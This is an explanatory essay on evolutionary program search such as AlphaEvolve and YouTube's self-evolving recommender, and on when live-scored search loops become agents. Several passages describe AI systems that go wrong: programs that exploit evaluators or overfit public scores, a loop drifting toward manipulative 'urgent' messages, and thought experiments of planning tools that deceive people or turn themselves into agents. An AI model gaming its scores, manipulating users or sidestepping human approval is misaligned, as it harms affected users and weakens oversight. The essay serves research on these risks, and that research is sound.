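# Evolutionary program search scored by real-world outcomes: when a search tool becomes an agent

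## How program search works and where its scores come from

Evolutionary program search improves computer programs by trial and selection. A language model writes variants of a program, an automatic test scores them, and the model builds on the better ones in the next round. People who build these systems usually regard them as tools, because the scoring happens inside a computer set aside for the job and the only output is code. The question is whether such a system is still just a tool when the score comes from live users, sales, laboratory equipment or software acting on the internet.

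### The loop, step by step

A person sets up the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes this process for AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's version of the method. The user writes a problem statement in ordinary language and supplies a first program, typically a naive one, along with the code that will score its successors. The search then runs automatically.

The proposer, here a language model, writes programs called candidates, and the evaluator scores each one. The archive stores past candidates and their scores. Promotion puts a winning candidate into lasting use. The pseudocode below adapts the loop in *AlphaEvolve*, by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), and adds promotion at the end.

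```
archive = [(first_program, evaluator(first_program))]

repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent, examples = choose(archive)
    prompt    = task + parent + examples + their scores
    candidate = proposer(prompt)
    score     = evaluator(candidate)
    add (candidate, score) to archive

winner = best(archive)
promote(winner)          # outside the loop, and optional
```

A search that only refines its current best program soon gets stuck, so it shouldn't always choose the top scorer as a parent. *EvoRank* (2026), a system that evolves code for ranking search results, splits its archive into semi-isolated groups called islands. It starts with two, opens up to five when progress stalls, and occasionally lets the islands exchange their best programs.

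The proposer then receives the parent's source code, its scores and a few other past programs. In an illustration from Novikov and colleagues, the parent is an image classifier with an accuracy of 0.862. The language model replies that the network has only three blocks of layers, and proposes edits that raise the number to six and change the training method. The edits are search-and-replace instructions that apply only to code the user has marked as open to change. An edit to a single parent is called a mutation, and one that combines two or more parents is called a crossover. Both terms come from older evolutionary computing, where the changes were random. *EvoMaestro* (2026) points out that a language model can instead tailor an edit to what the code does.

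The evaluator runs the candidate program and returns one or more scores. This may take seconds or, in AlphaEvolve's case, on the order of 100 hours of computing. Easy tests can come first, so that faulty programs are eliminated before they use much computing time. The loop ends at a time limit, a target score or a maximum number of programs. According to *EvoMaestro*, every existing system runs this loop without a person in it. People work outside the loop, and that work can take a lot of effort. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would steer AlphaEvolve toward valid solutions.

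Scoring rules are hard to write partly because the outcome that matters is often slow or expensive to measure. A proxy metric is a quicker, cheaper measurement used in its place. For example, the retailer Coolblue wanted to hold the right amount of stock, but scored candidates on the error of a 28-day demand forecast (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). A guardrail metric is a measurement that must not get worse while another improves, such as a website's error rate while engineers work on its speed.

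Program search normally changes the text of a program and leaves the language model's parameters alone. This distinguishes it from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, usually by adjusting the numerical parameters of a neural network. Any improvements program search makes are stored in the archive, where a person can read them.

### From FunSearch to late 2026

Programmers used genetic programming to evolve programs long before language models existed, but they had to write the mutation rules by hand. In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch replaced those rules with a language model. It evolved a single Python function of ten to twenty lines, needed an evaluator that finished within 20 minutes on one processor, and used millions of samples from the model.

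AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025. It edits whole files, up to hundreds of lines in any programming language, and can optimize several metrics at once. Its most famous result is a procedure for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the previous best, from 1969, took 49. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

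AlphaEvolve also needs thousands of samples instead of millions. This may be the most important difference for where the score can come from, because nobody could run a million trials on customers or in a laboratory, while a few hundred could be feasible. Recent searches are often that short. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, capped theirs at 100 rounds on problems such as cloud scheduling and database queries. Coolblue improved its forecast in about 200.

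By late 2026 the method is both a commercial product and an ordinary research tool. Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July. The payments company Klarna ran nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks and doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines, and FM Logistic improved its warehouse routing by 10.4%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists Google's own uses, including database maintenance, cache policies and the circuits of its next AI chips. Outside Google, researchers can use open-source frameworks such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (October 2026), Gu, Kemeny and colleagues used their own evolutionary search on eight quantum-computing tasks. In seven of them, it reduced the number of both qubits and Toffoli gates, which are resource-intensive.

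Google's cloud service supplies candidate programs, and the user scores them and sends the scores back. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius note that the evaluator "can be running anywhere". They describe it as a deterministic script, which a trial on live customers is not. But the scores sent to Google are numbers, and they have the same form whether they come from a sales database or a test file.

### How far a score reaches

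Anything that produces a score can serve as the evaluator, so it helps to order evaluators by how far a candidate program's effects reach while it is being scored.

A proof checker, a program that accepts or rejects a formal proof, is the source of scores with the least contact with the outside world. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Kohli (2026) has teams of language-model agents write quantum programs and prove their correctness and resource use in Lean, a widely used checker. Kohli presents this as automated discovery and does not call it evolution. A fixed dataset comes next. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) evolves search programs that rank documents for biology queries, and scores them by comparing each ranking with hidden answers. The prompt forbids reading those answers, to prevent an evaluator exploit, in which a program gets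 a high score without doing the task.

Scoring candidates in a simulator, a program that imitates some part of the world, has no greater physical effect, but the scores are only as good as the imitation. *EvoSignal* (2026) evolves programs for traffic lights and scores them on simulated traffic. Timing candidates on real hardware goes a step further. AlphaEvolve tuned part of Google's matrix-multiplication code by running candidates on TPUs, Google's AI chips, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory has run AlphaEvolve's candidates on the processors of its Frontier supercomputer. These candidates draw power and occupy a machine, but they have little other effect if the machine is set aside for testing.

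All of these can be closed evaluators, meaning that their effects stay inside a computer set aside for testing. Engineers also use the phrase "closed loop", as Oak Ridge does, to mean only that results feed back into the next proposal. A loop that is closed in this sense can still have an evaluator whose effects reach outside the test computer.

In a laboratory experiment, the candidate might be a recipe that a robot mixes and measures, so scoring it uses up materials and a mistake can damage equipment. Novikov and colleagues put tasks that need manual experimentation outside AlphaEvolve's scope. With live users or markets, candidates are usually scored by an A/B test, which randomly assigns people to the current version or the new one and compares the results. YouTube, for instance, has tested machine-proposed changes to its recommendation system on its viewers. An agent on the open internet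 has the widest reach, such as a trading program that has its own account and is scored by its profit. In all these settings, each scoring run is a live trial, meaning that the candidate affects real people, markets, equipment or outside computer systems. A live-scored loop is one that selects candidates at least partly on the results of live trials.

A search loop is live if a candidate program has to act on someone to get its score. A commercial metric does not by itself make a loop live. *EvoRank* scores its ranking code on measures of bookings and revenue, but a company can compute such measures from records of past customers without showing anything to current ones.

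Most searches today use closed evaluators, mainly because they take less time and money. Cheng and colleagues explain that simulators can be orders of magnitude faster than the real system, and that the real system's code is often too large for a language model's input. Most of their searches took a few hours and cost less than several tens of dollars. They add that simulators of complex systems are hard to build if they must be both accurate and inexpensive to run. Where no good simulator exists, expense and accuracy are instead reasons to measure the real system.

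### Google's scheduling rule

One of AlphaEvolve's first industrial uses is close to the border between a search tool and an agent. Google's data centres run on Borg, a system that assigns incoming computing jobs to machines. Poor assignments leave resources unusable. For example, a machine may run out of memory while many of its processors are idle, so no further job fits. Novikov and colleagues used an early version of AlphaEvolve to look for a better assignment rule, starting from the one already in production. The rule calculates a priority for each machine from the job's needs and the machine's free capacity, and Borg favours the machine with the highest priority.

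The winner is a seven-line Python function. Write *c* for the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* for the share of its free memory. The rule is then

priority = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

The last two terms add up to 2 when *c* and *m* are equal, and to more when they differ, so the rule favours machines that the job would fill evenly. Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 GB of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 32 GB free has *c* = *m* = 0.5 and a priority of −3. A machine with 16 processors and 20 GB free has *c* = 0.25 and *m* = 0.8, for a priority of about −4.6. The job would leave the second machine with 12 free processors but only 4 GB of free memory, so some of those processors could be stranded.

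The scores that guided the search came from a simulator of Google's data centres, which replayed historical snapshots of workloads and capacity. The team then tested the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. It beat the production rule, and the team decided to roll it out to the entire fleet. The published account describes no approval procedure and no earlier trial on part of the fleet. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. It had been in production for over a year when Google DeepMind published its announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

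This search was closed, and its very large effect came from promoting the rule it found. Borg had already filtered out machines that could not run the job, so a poor ranking would have wasted capacity without breaking anything. The 0.7% figure came later, as a check on the simulator, and the published account does not describe it being fed back into the archive.

Google could make this search live-scored without changing the pseudocode. It would let candidates schedule real jobs on a slice of the fleet and record the capacity they recovered as their score. Even without that step, promotion links successive searches. A second search would presumably start from AlphaEvolve's own rule and use snapshots of a fleet that this rule had been packing for a year. AlphaEvolve's work on matrix multiplication created a similar link. The tuned code ran 23% faster on average and cut training time by 1%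 for Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve uses as its proposer.

### Why a closed loop looks like a tool

Google DeepMind calls AlphaEvolve a coding agent, but the label refers to how it chains model calls and code edits together, and formal definitions of an agent require more than that. The argument that such a loop is a tool depends on there being time between the end of the search and any consequences, when people can read the result, test it and decline to use it.

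In many published cases, a person can realistically read the evolved program. The scheduling rule is one formula, and Novikov and colleagues preferred it to a deep reinforcement learning approach partly because it performed better and partly because engineers could interpret, debug and predict it. *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison on a simulated moon landing. Its best evolved program has 59 lines and landed successfully 70% of the time, against 60% for a neural network with about 10,000 parameters. The ten-point lead is weak evidence, since each evolved program's fitness was based on ten landings, and the network earned a higher average reward, 214 to 144. The program is still clearly easier to read, and an engineer can look up the altitude at which it starts braking and change it.

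Developers can also test the finished program on data that the search didn't use. In the matrix-multiplication case, Google held out half of the input shapes for this testing. A formal proof, where one is available, covers every input in the specification.

Promotion, the last line of the pseudocode, is optional. Dmitrii Batkovich of the software company JetBrains, an AlphaEvolve customer, says, "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision." A promoted program is usually ordinary software that runs without the proposer and no longer changes. *EvoSignal*'s chosen program runs the traffic lights with no language model involved, and *Evolving Loop Programs* (2026), a search for better ways to run existing AI models, freezes each selected program before deployment.

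This argument seems right for a search like the scheduling one, but its premises can weaken even while the evaluator stays closed. Cheng and colleagues understood every program their searches produced, but they expect searches to spread across larger systems and consider legibility there an open problem. In *MadEvolve*, a search for cosmology algorithms, Li, Zang and Münchmeyer (2026) have a language model write a report explaining each winner. This helps, but it means relying on a model's account of code that a model wrote. Tests can also mislead. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) rescored programs from competitive programming tasks on private tests and found that two of four frameworks had overfitted to the public score on at least 30% of their problems.

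Shorter programs, better tests and slower releases can repair those weaknesses. But in a live trial, a candidate program has to act before it has a score, and care at the release stage cannot change that. An engineer can still read the resulting program and keep it out of lasting service, but the people in the trial will already have used it.

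## Tests for whether a search loop is an agent

Having effects during scoring is not enough to make a search loop an agent. An ordinary A/B test also affects a company's customers before anyone has approved the result, and nobody would call it an agent. Researchers have suggested stricter tests for agency, some of which count program search as an agent even when its evaluator is closed.

### Selection and control

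In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski argues that people use "optimization" for two different things, selection and control. His example of selection is simulated annealing, a search algorithm that repeatedly builds a possible solution and measures how good it is, then outputs one choice at the end. It can try anything in its search space, its earlier attempts don't change how good an option is, and only the final output matters.

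His example of control is a heat-seeking missile. It has sensors and steering, but it flies only one path and can't go back to try another. Each turn affects both the outcome and which turns are still possible. To judge how well the missile optimizes, an observer has to compare its path with paths it never flew, whereas a selection process tries and scores its alternatives.

Program search with a closed evaluator is selection by all of these tests, but a good search also contains some control. Demski points out that each evaluation uses processing time that the search can't get back, so the choice of what to evaluate next matters, and planning evaluations may help when they are slow. Chess programs instead use selection within control. Playing a real game is control because every move counts, but the program picks each move by searching through thousands of possible ones.

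Demski gives no formal definition, but he considers several ways to distinguish selection from control. One is the quality of the feedback. Simulated annealing gets a full score for each option, while a missile gets the result of its flight too late to change anything. This test works well in an extreme case. If each evaluation took unlimited resources, a search could test nothing and would have to get its one answer right the first time, like a controller. But stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, works from imperfect feedback, and he still considers it selection. A chess program can't measure the true quality of a move either. A thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller.

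Selection and control can't always be told apart by whether early choices affect later ones. In selection, every option stays available and as good as it was, while a controller's early moves can spoil later ones or rule them out. But Demski also counts the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines, as control. A gambler faces several machines with different average payouts, doesn't know which is best, and has to choose one for each play. The averages never change, so no play makes a later one better or worse. Demski counts this as control because the gambler really wins or loses money each time. Each play also provides information about a machine, so the gambler has to weigh trying an uncertain machine against staying with the one that looks best so far.

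A live trial often has this structure. Suppose a shop has two versions of its checkout page and 10,000 visitors. One version sells to 5% of visitors and the other to 4%, but the shop doesn't know this. If it splits the visitors evenly, it makes 450 sales. Had it shown everyone the better page, it would have made 500. The 50 missing sales are its regret, which for *T* trials is

regret = *T*μ\* − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_T)

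where μ\* is the average payoff of the best option and μₜ is the average payoff of the option used in trial *t*. A shop that cares only about finding the better page can ignore regret and keep the even split until it is sure. A shop that also cares about this month's sales should move visitors toward the page that seems better before it is sure. The pages and the visitors are the same in both cases, and what makes the problem control is that the shop counts the sales it loses along the way.

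Demski likes best the dividing line between offline and online algorithms. An offline algorithm can perform terribly for millions of steps as long as it ends well, while an online one has to do acceptably at every step and cope with a world that changes as it runs. For example, engineers would hesitate to train a neural network by gradient descent in a website's live code, because the network's performance can drop sharply before it improves. Demski's counterexample is natural selection, which is obviously selection but looks much more like an online algorithm, because it has no test phase and every organism lives or dies in the real world.

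Live-scored program search resembles natural selection in this respect, and can therefore be selection and control at once. Demski suggests that selection and control may be kinds of analysis more than kinds of system, though he says he is still somewhat confused about the issue. Both analyses are worth doing for a live-scored loop. Engineers who want only the final program will treat a failed candidate as information, but it also affected the customers who received it.

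### Searching a model or searching the world

John Wentworth, in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021), thinks the important difference between searches is where the options are. His example is finding the rock in a pile whose mass comes closest to a reference weight without exceeding it. One way is to compare the rocks on a balance, discarding any that are heavier than the reference and keeping the heaviest one so far. This is search in the territory, meaning the world itself. The other way is to weigh every rock once, enter the masses in a spreadsheet, run the same algorithm on the numbers, and then find the winning rock in the pile. This is search in a map, meaning a model of the world.

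A map is useful because people can build it before they know what they will look for and reuse it for other questions. It also adds sources of error, such as a badly calibrated scale or a rock recorded in the wrong row. Searching the territory avoids these errors because it needs fewer assumptions. Google searched a map when it looked for its scheduling rule, using a simulator in place of its data centres. A live-scored loop searches the territory and, like the balance, has the advantage of not relying on a simulator that could be wrong.

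Several readers replied to Wentworth that the difference is a matter of degree. One gave the example of a missile that flies by GPS to roughly the right place and then uses its sensors to find the target. A program search could similarly discard most candidates in a simulator and try the remaining few on users.

Searching the territory is also not always risky. Wentworth's distinction depends on where an option is, regardless of whether trying it affects anyone. Weighing a rock on a balance doesn't change the rock, and AlphaEvolve's timing runs on real chips, which also searched the territory, were almost as harmless.

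### Would the system act differently in a different world?

A search can affect the world without being aimed at that effect, so the effect alone doesn't show that the search is an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if those actions had different consequences. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit is an agent, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

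Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy. It moves in the chosen direction with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese by going where it meant to, or by slipping left when the cheese happens to be there:

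P(cheese if it chooses right) = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

Choosing left succeeds with probability 0.30, so the mouse should choose right. If the experimenter changes *q* to 0.1, the cheese is usually on the left, and the success probabilities for left and right swap. A mouse that has learned about the change will then choose left. It will also switch if the experimenter instead makes the ice so slippery that *p* falls to 0.25. The mouse is an agent because it changes its choice when the consequences of its choices change.

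The same kind of experiment can identify the mouse's goal. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to changes in the ice. The cheese is therefore the goal, and the position is only a means to it. In all these experiments, the mouse needs a chance to learn, for example over many runs with the changed ice. A sudden change in a single run would reveal nothing, because the mouse couldn't adapt to it.

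Whether a system counts as an agent depends on how much of it the experimenter includes. Kenton and colleagues imagine a heater altered so that it cools the room. A thermostat already on the wall would still switch it on in the cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, they conclude that the training process in reinforcement learning is an agent, while the policy it produces generally is not, because the policy no longer changes once training ends.

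Kenton and colleagues do not discuss program search, but we can reasonably infer what their definition implies for it. Google's promoted scheduling rule is a fixed formula that would go on weighing memory even if machines never ran short of it. If Google's simulator had contained machines with unlimited memory, however, the search would presumably have produced a rule that ignored memory. So under their definition the loop of proposer, evaluator and archive is an agent, even though its evaluator is closed, and the promoted program is not.

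If this inference is right, a live score mainly changes what a search can influence and does not turn the search into an agent. In Google's case, the candidate affected a simulated fleet, which determined the score. A live-scored loop might instead evolve a program for sending messages to a shop's customers. The candidate would affect the customers, and their purchases would determine the score. If customers began to buy more in response to messages that sounded urgent, the loop would start to select programs that sent such messages, even if its instructions never mentioned urgency. Kenton and colleagues treat this kind of adaptation as the test of whether a system's influence on something is goal-directed or incidental.

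A closed evaluator may also respond to people in this way. Earlier researchers had suggested scoring a recommendation system on clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that the system would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues show that whether this works depends on where the model comes from. If engineers fit it to the clicks of past users, a change in how people's opinions respond to recommendations will change the predictions, and through them the recommendations, so the system is still influencing people in a goal-directed way. The same could be true of a search that scores programs on records of past customers, although its candidates would reach new customers only after promotion.

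The analyst also has to choose what to include in the model, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this choice can determine whether the method finds an agent. If the model includes only programs and scores, a loop scored by live outcomes looks the same as a closed one, as it would to Google's cloud service. The difference appears once the model also includes customers, stock or equipment.

### Is the definition too broad?

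A definition that counts a search for a scheduling formula as an agent may seem useless for judging risk, and other accounts do require more. Demski was responding to work on "mesa-optimizers", optimizers that a training process produces inside a trained model. That work uses "optimizer" only for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an explicit objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't qualify, because it doesn't search. Program search easily qualifies, so requiring internal search excludes plants but not closed loops. Demski thinks of plants as relatively agent-like because they achieve complicated goals in complicated environments, even though they do no apparent search.

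Kenton and colleagues list an alternative account, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, that is much harder to satisfy. It requires self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. A basic program search has a kind of coherence, because it applies one scoring rule consistently. But it has no model of itself, and its selection step only compares scores already in the archive. Kenton and colleagues reply that Ngo has a much stronger kind of agency in mind and that each of his properties is open to interpretation. They regard passing their own test as necessary for goal-directedness, because a system that would not adapt can't be trying to influence anything systematically.

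Richens and Everitt (2024) make one demanding standard mathematically precise in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. They prove that an agent able to perform well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it, which predicts what would happen if someone intervened. The closer the agent comes to the best possible performance, the more accurate its model must be. A program search can pass the easier test of adapting to a change without having such a model in advance, by running new trials after the change. The theorems apply to tasks such as classification, in which the decision does not affect the environment, so they leave out the case that matters most for live scoring, in which a candidate program may change how customers behave.

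The objection is right that the label alone is little evidence of danger, since a closed search for a scheduling formula also gets it. The definition is still useful for working out which parts of the world a loop's choices respond to. The stronger accounts focus on planning, which in program search is most likely to occur in the proposer. A language model that reads the archive may well have some ability to predict how customers or machines will respond to a program, which the selection step lacks. A loop that doesn't plan can also do harm. Demski notes that a controller with no internal search might still optimize powerfully for the wrong thing, although it would not plan a betrayal.

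### Tools and the step between answer and action

The case for treating program search as a tool goes back to Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of an organisation that worked on the risks of advanced AI. Karnofsky described a tool as software that first calculates which action would maximize some quantity, based on existing data, and then presents the result in a form people can understand. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. As long as the calculation is a separate step, programmers can choose what follows it. Karnofsky believed the calculation was separate in most or all modern software and expected that it could still be kept separate in very advanced AI. He also saw no reason for a tool to deceive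 its users, since neither step directs it to maximize anything in the world.

Closed program search fits this description well, but live-scored search does not, because instead of using "existing data" it has to create its data by carrying out the actions it is comparing. A person could restore the separation by approving each trial, but even a search as short as Coolblue's would have needed about 200 approvals.

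Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, expects competition to erode this kind of approval. If a human overseer accounts for half of a trading algorithm's delay, speeding up everything else can at most double its speed. How much this matters for live-scored search depends on how long each trial lasts. An hour spent approving a candidate adds less than 1% to the time of a week-long A/B test. If a trial takes a second, the same hour would make the search impractical, and the operator would be under strong pressure to approve candidates in batches or not at all.

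Gwern also argues that agents learn better because choosing which data to collect is itself an action. Researchers who check a medical trial's results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the sample that a fixed design would need. A good bandit algorithm has lower regret than any fixed plan and can also be better at identifying the best option. These well-established statistical results are good reasons to let a search choose its own live trials. Gwern goes further, arguing that an agent can always match a tool because it could choose to do nothing except communicate. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and a long enough horizon for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses. The argument also covers only performance, so it doesn't settle whether the extra performance is worth the extra risk.

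Gwern thinks Google Maps is less passive than it looks. Many drivers follow its directions, which changes the traffic and can make driving in an area worse. Google's scheduling rule had the same kind of effect once the company promoted it.

Another worry is that a powerful search inside a tool may find a harmful plan that its users never considered, and they would then have to recognize it as harmful from the tool's description. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that software starts to find "creative" plans once it is capable enough. Gwern quotes this passage and concludes that a tool can't be both very capable and free of such plans.

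Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) explains why the description may not help. If the tool ranks its answers by whether people will agree that its summary was good, the top answer could be to kill all humans, summarized as curing them. His *Tools want to become agents* (2014) adds that the most effective plan for reaching a goal may use the AI itself as a resource, so a planning tool might recommend turning itself into an agent. Both are thought experiments about very capable planners, but the point about human reactions also matters for much simpler systems, because a live-scored loop may select programs by reactions such as clicks or ratings.

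*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that aims to keep the intelligence and remove the agency. It is designed to explain the world instead of acting in it to imitate or please people. One part generates theories that account for the available data, another uses those theories to answer questions, and both explicitly track their uncertainty. In program search, such a system could predict how a candidate program would perform and how reliable that prediction was, and people would decide which trials to run. Some live trials would still be necessary because predictions would be least certain for unfamiliar programs. If an operator connected the predictions to software that ran the trials automatically, the whole loop would again choose actions by their results, even though the predictor was not itself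 an agent.

### Six questions to ask of a loop

Checking a particular loop for each property behind these definitions is more useful than arguing over whether to call it an agent.

1. Does the path from candidate to score leave the sandbox, or test computer? To find out, someone has to trace every step by which a candidate's behaviour becomes a number, including any customers or equipment along the way. For Google's scheduling search the answer is no.

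2. Do trial outcomes matter in themselves? A bad candidate in a simulator wastes some computing time, while a bad checkout page loses real sales. If the answer is yes, the loop is doing control as well as selection, and its operator has to limit the harm from each trial as well as choose a good winner. An ordinary A/B test gets a yes to both questions so far.

3. Do trials alter later trials? This effect is called carry-over. Customers who had a bad experience may not come back, and a laboratory robot may use up a chemical that the next recipe needs. In the bandit problem every outcome matters but there is no carry-over, because the machines pay out at the same average rates whatever the gambler does.

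4. Does selection look far enough ahead to reward that? A loop that scores each messaging program on one week's sales gives it no credit for making customers easier to sell to the following month. A loop that scores programs on a year of sales does. Carry-over without such a reward can still distort the scores, but with it the loop can favour programs that reshape their surroundings to raise later scores. Designers may also create this reward by accident, as research on hidden incentives has found.

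5. Does the proposer plan across trials? A language model with access to the archive could suggest a candidate that it expects to score badly, because the result would be informative. Human experimenters do this all the time. It could also suggest a candidate because of what that candidate would do to the conditions of later trials, and then planning could produce the long-range effects that a short-sighted scoring rule does not reward.

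6. Do winners stay in force without a separate decision? Google's scheduling rule needed one. If the best candidate instead takes over automatically and the next round starts from there, promotion has moved inside the loop, and the search becomes a system that runs continuously, with no point at which it has to wait for a person.

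## Scoring programs by live trials on users

YouTube has one of the best-documented search loops that take scores from live users. The loop searches for improvements to the model that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page and tests the most promising ones on people using the site. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop's design and reports nine of its discoveries.

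The loop closely resembles program search. A language model, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes changes to the ranking model's code, typically about ten lines in a definition of about a thousand. Each proposal edits the configuration already in production, whereas AlphaEvolve evolves a population of programs. The record of past attempts helps the language model choose a good edit.

### How the YouTube loop works

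Wang and colleagues describe the search as two optimization problems, one inside the other. The inner one is ordinary machine learning. A ranking model learns from logs of past viewing by minimizing a prediction error, called the loss. Before training starts, someone has to choose the training algorithm, the structure of the network and the reward, which defines what counts as a good outcome. Write Φ for all these choices, *D* for the logs, and θ for the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Training then finds

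θ\*(Φ) = the θ that minimizes *L*(*D*, θ, Φ)

The loss *L* is a proxy metric. YouTube actually wants viewers to be satisfied over the long term, and it estimates this with business metrics *M*, measured on live traffic. The outer problem is to find

Φ\* = the Φ that maximizes *M*(θ\*(Φ)), subject to *G*(Φ) ≤ *C*

where *G* stands for costs such as training time and *C* for the limit on them. Success at the inner problem doesn't guarantee success at the outer one. A model that predicts only clicks will have a lower loss than one that predicts clicks and satisfaction, simply because its task is easier.

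Live metrics are noisy and take days or weeks to arrive, so the system divides the work between a fast loop and a slow one. The fast loop runs every five minutes to propose changes, train models and score them on proxy metrics. It uses the loss to score changes to the training algorithm or the network. A new reward changes what the loss measures, so the loop scores reward changes with other measurements, such as how well the model's predictions match the videos that people went on to watch for a long time. It also queries the logs for signals that might belong in the reward.

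The slow loop runs once a day. A language model ranks the candidates by their predicted performance on live traffic. The system then trains any new entries in the top group, assigns them production traffic, collects their live metrics and shuts down experiments that have fallen out of the group. Both loops read from and write to a shared experiment journal, which serves as the archive. Viewers' responses to past candidates therefore influence the fast loop's next proposals, even though the fast loop calculates its scores offline.

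The proposer does much better when it can see the journal. Wang and colleagues ran an offline comparison in which the language model explored 70 ideas per run. Its average normalized loss, where lower is better, was −0.84 with the full history sorted by score and 1.05 without any history.

The slow loop's prompt includes a guardrail metric, "Keep Metric#3 ≤ +1%", as an instruction to the language model that ranks the candidates. The published account describes no separate program that would stop a trial when a candidate crosses the limit, though YouTube may well have one. The instruction is also weakest for new candidates, because the journal has no live results for them yet and the language model has to predict whether they will stay within the limit.

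People must give the fast loop an initial research idea and review the metrics that the slow loop has collected. Nobody has to approve the individual trials in between.

### What the YouTube loop found

Wang and colleagues report seven discoveries on the main surface, the part of YouTube where the search mostly ran. They measured each one's effect on that surface and on YouTube as a whole. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

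| Change | YouTube-level metric | Surface-level metric |
|---|---|---|
| New training algorithm | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| Training four times faster | −0.01% (−0.05 to 0.03) | +0.06% (−0.02 to 0.13) |
| Training twice as fast again | +0.01% (−0.03 to 0.05) | +0.09% (0.04 to 0.15) |
| New network structure | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% (0.08 to 0.21) |
| Refinement of that structure | −0.02% (−0.05 to 0.01) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
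| New reward formula | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| Tuning of reward parameters | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |

Four of the seven significantly improved the YouTube-level metric, and six improved the surface-level one. The two speed-ups were meant to save training time without hurting the metrics, so a near-zero change in them was a success. On a second surface, the system found two more improvements, including a new network structure that raised the surface-level metric by 1.10% (0.98 to 1.22).

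These gains are small, as are those from most changes to a mature product. On the YouTube-level metric, the system's improvements beat, on average, 64% of the launches that engineers had made by hand on the same surface in the previous six months. On the surface-level metric, they beat 73%. The comparison includes only successful changes, so it doesn't show how many failed trials each method needed.

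The new workflow runs on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with 1 to 10 by hand. Wang and colleagues don't say how many of these reach live viewers. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months, a small fraction of an engineer's cost, so proposing candidates is no longer the expensive part.

The last row of the table is the clearest case of search on live scores alone. The system tuned four parameters of the reward without any offline metric, so it could score a setting only by trying it on viewers. In two weeks it found a setting that improved both metrics, which engineers had failed to do in several months. Tuning parameters is much simpler than writing programs, and because the slow loop runs once a day, the system could have made only about 14 rounds of decisions. For the other discoveries, the fast loop could discard a poor candidate before any viewer saw it, but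 here the only protection was the language model's judgement about which settings to try.

Other companies have built similar loops. *AgentX* (2026) describes a production system that generates ideas for a recommender, writes the code, evaluates it and learns from the results. In *A/B Agent* (2026), each round of experiments ran on 10% of production traffic, alongside a control group of the same size. *AutoLR* (2026) groups YouTube's system with AgentX and a Meta system that coordinates ranking experiments over days or weeks.

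### What a failed trial costs

Whiteson and Stone (2006), in *On-Line Evolutionary Computation for Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Domains*, pointed out that evolutionary search can try disastrous policies in a simulator without real losses. When a robot learning in the real world tries a policy that takes it over a cliff, the damage is real and costs money.

A live trial can harm the users in it. If YouTube tries a reward setting that favours the wrong videos, some viewers get worse recommendations until the experiment ends. That harm is mild, but a loop that tested loan terms or medical advice in the same way could do serious damage with each bad candidate.

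Exploration has a price even when no candidate is terrible, and how much it matters depends on the objective. A search that cares only about its final choice tries to minimize what statisticians call simple regret:

simple regret = μ\* − μ_W

where μ\* is the true average payoff of the best candidate available and μ_W is the winner's. A search that also has to perform well along the way tries to minimize its total loss over all trials, which is the regret of the bandit problem.

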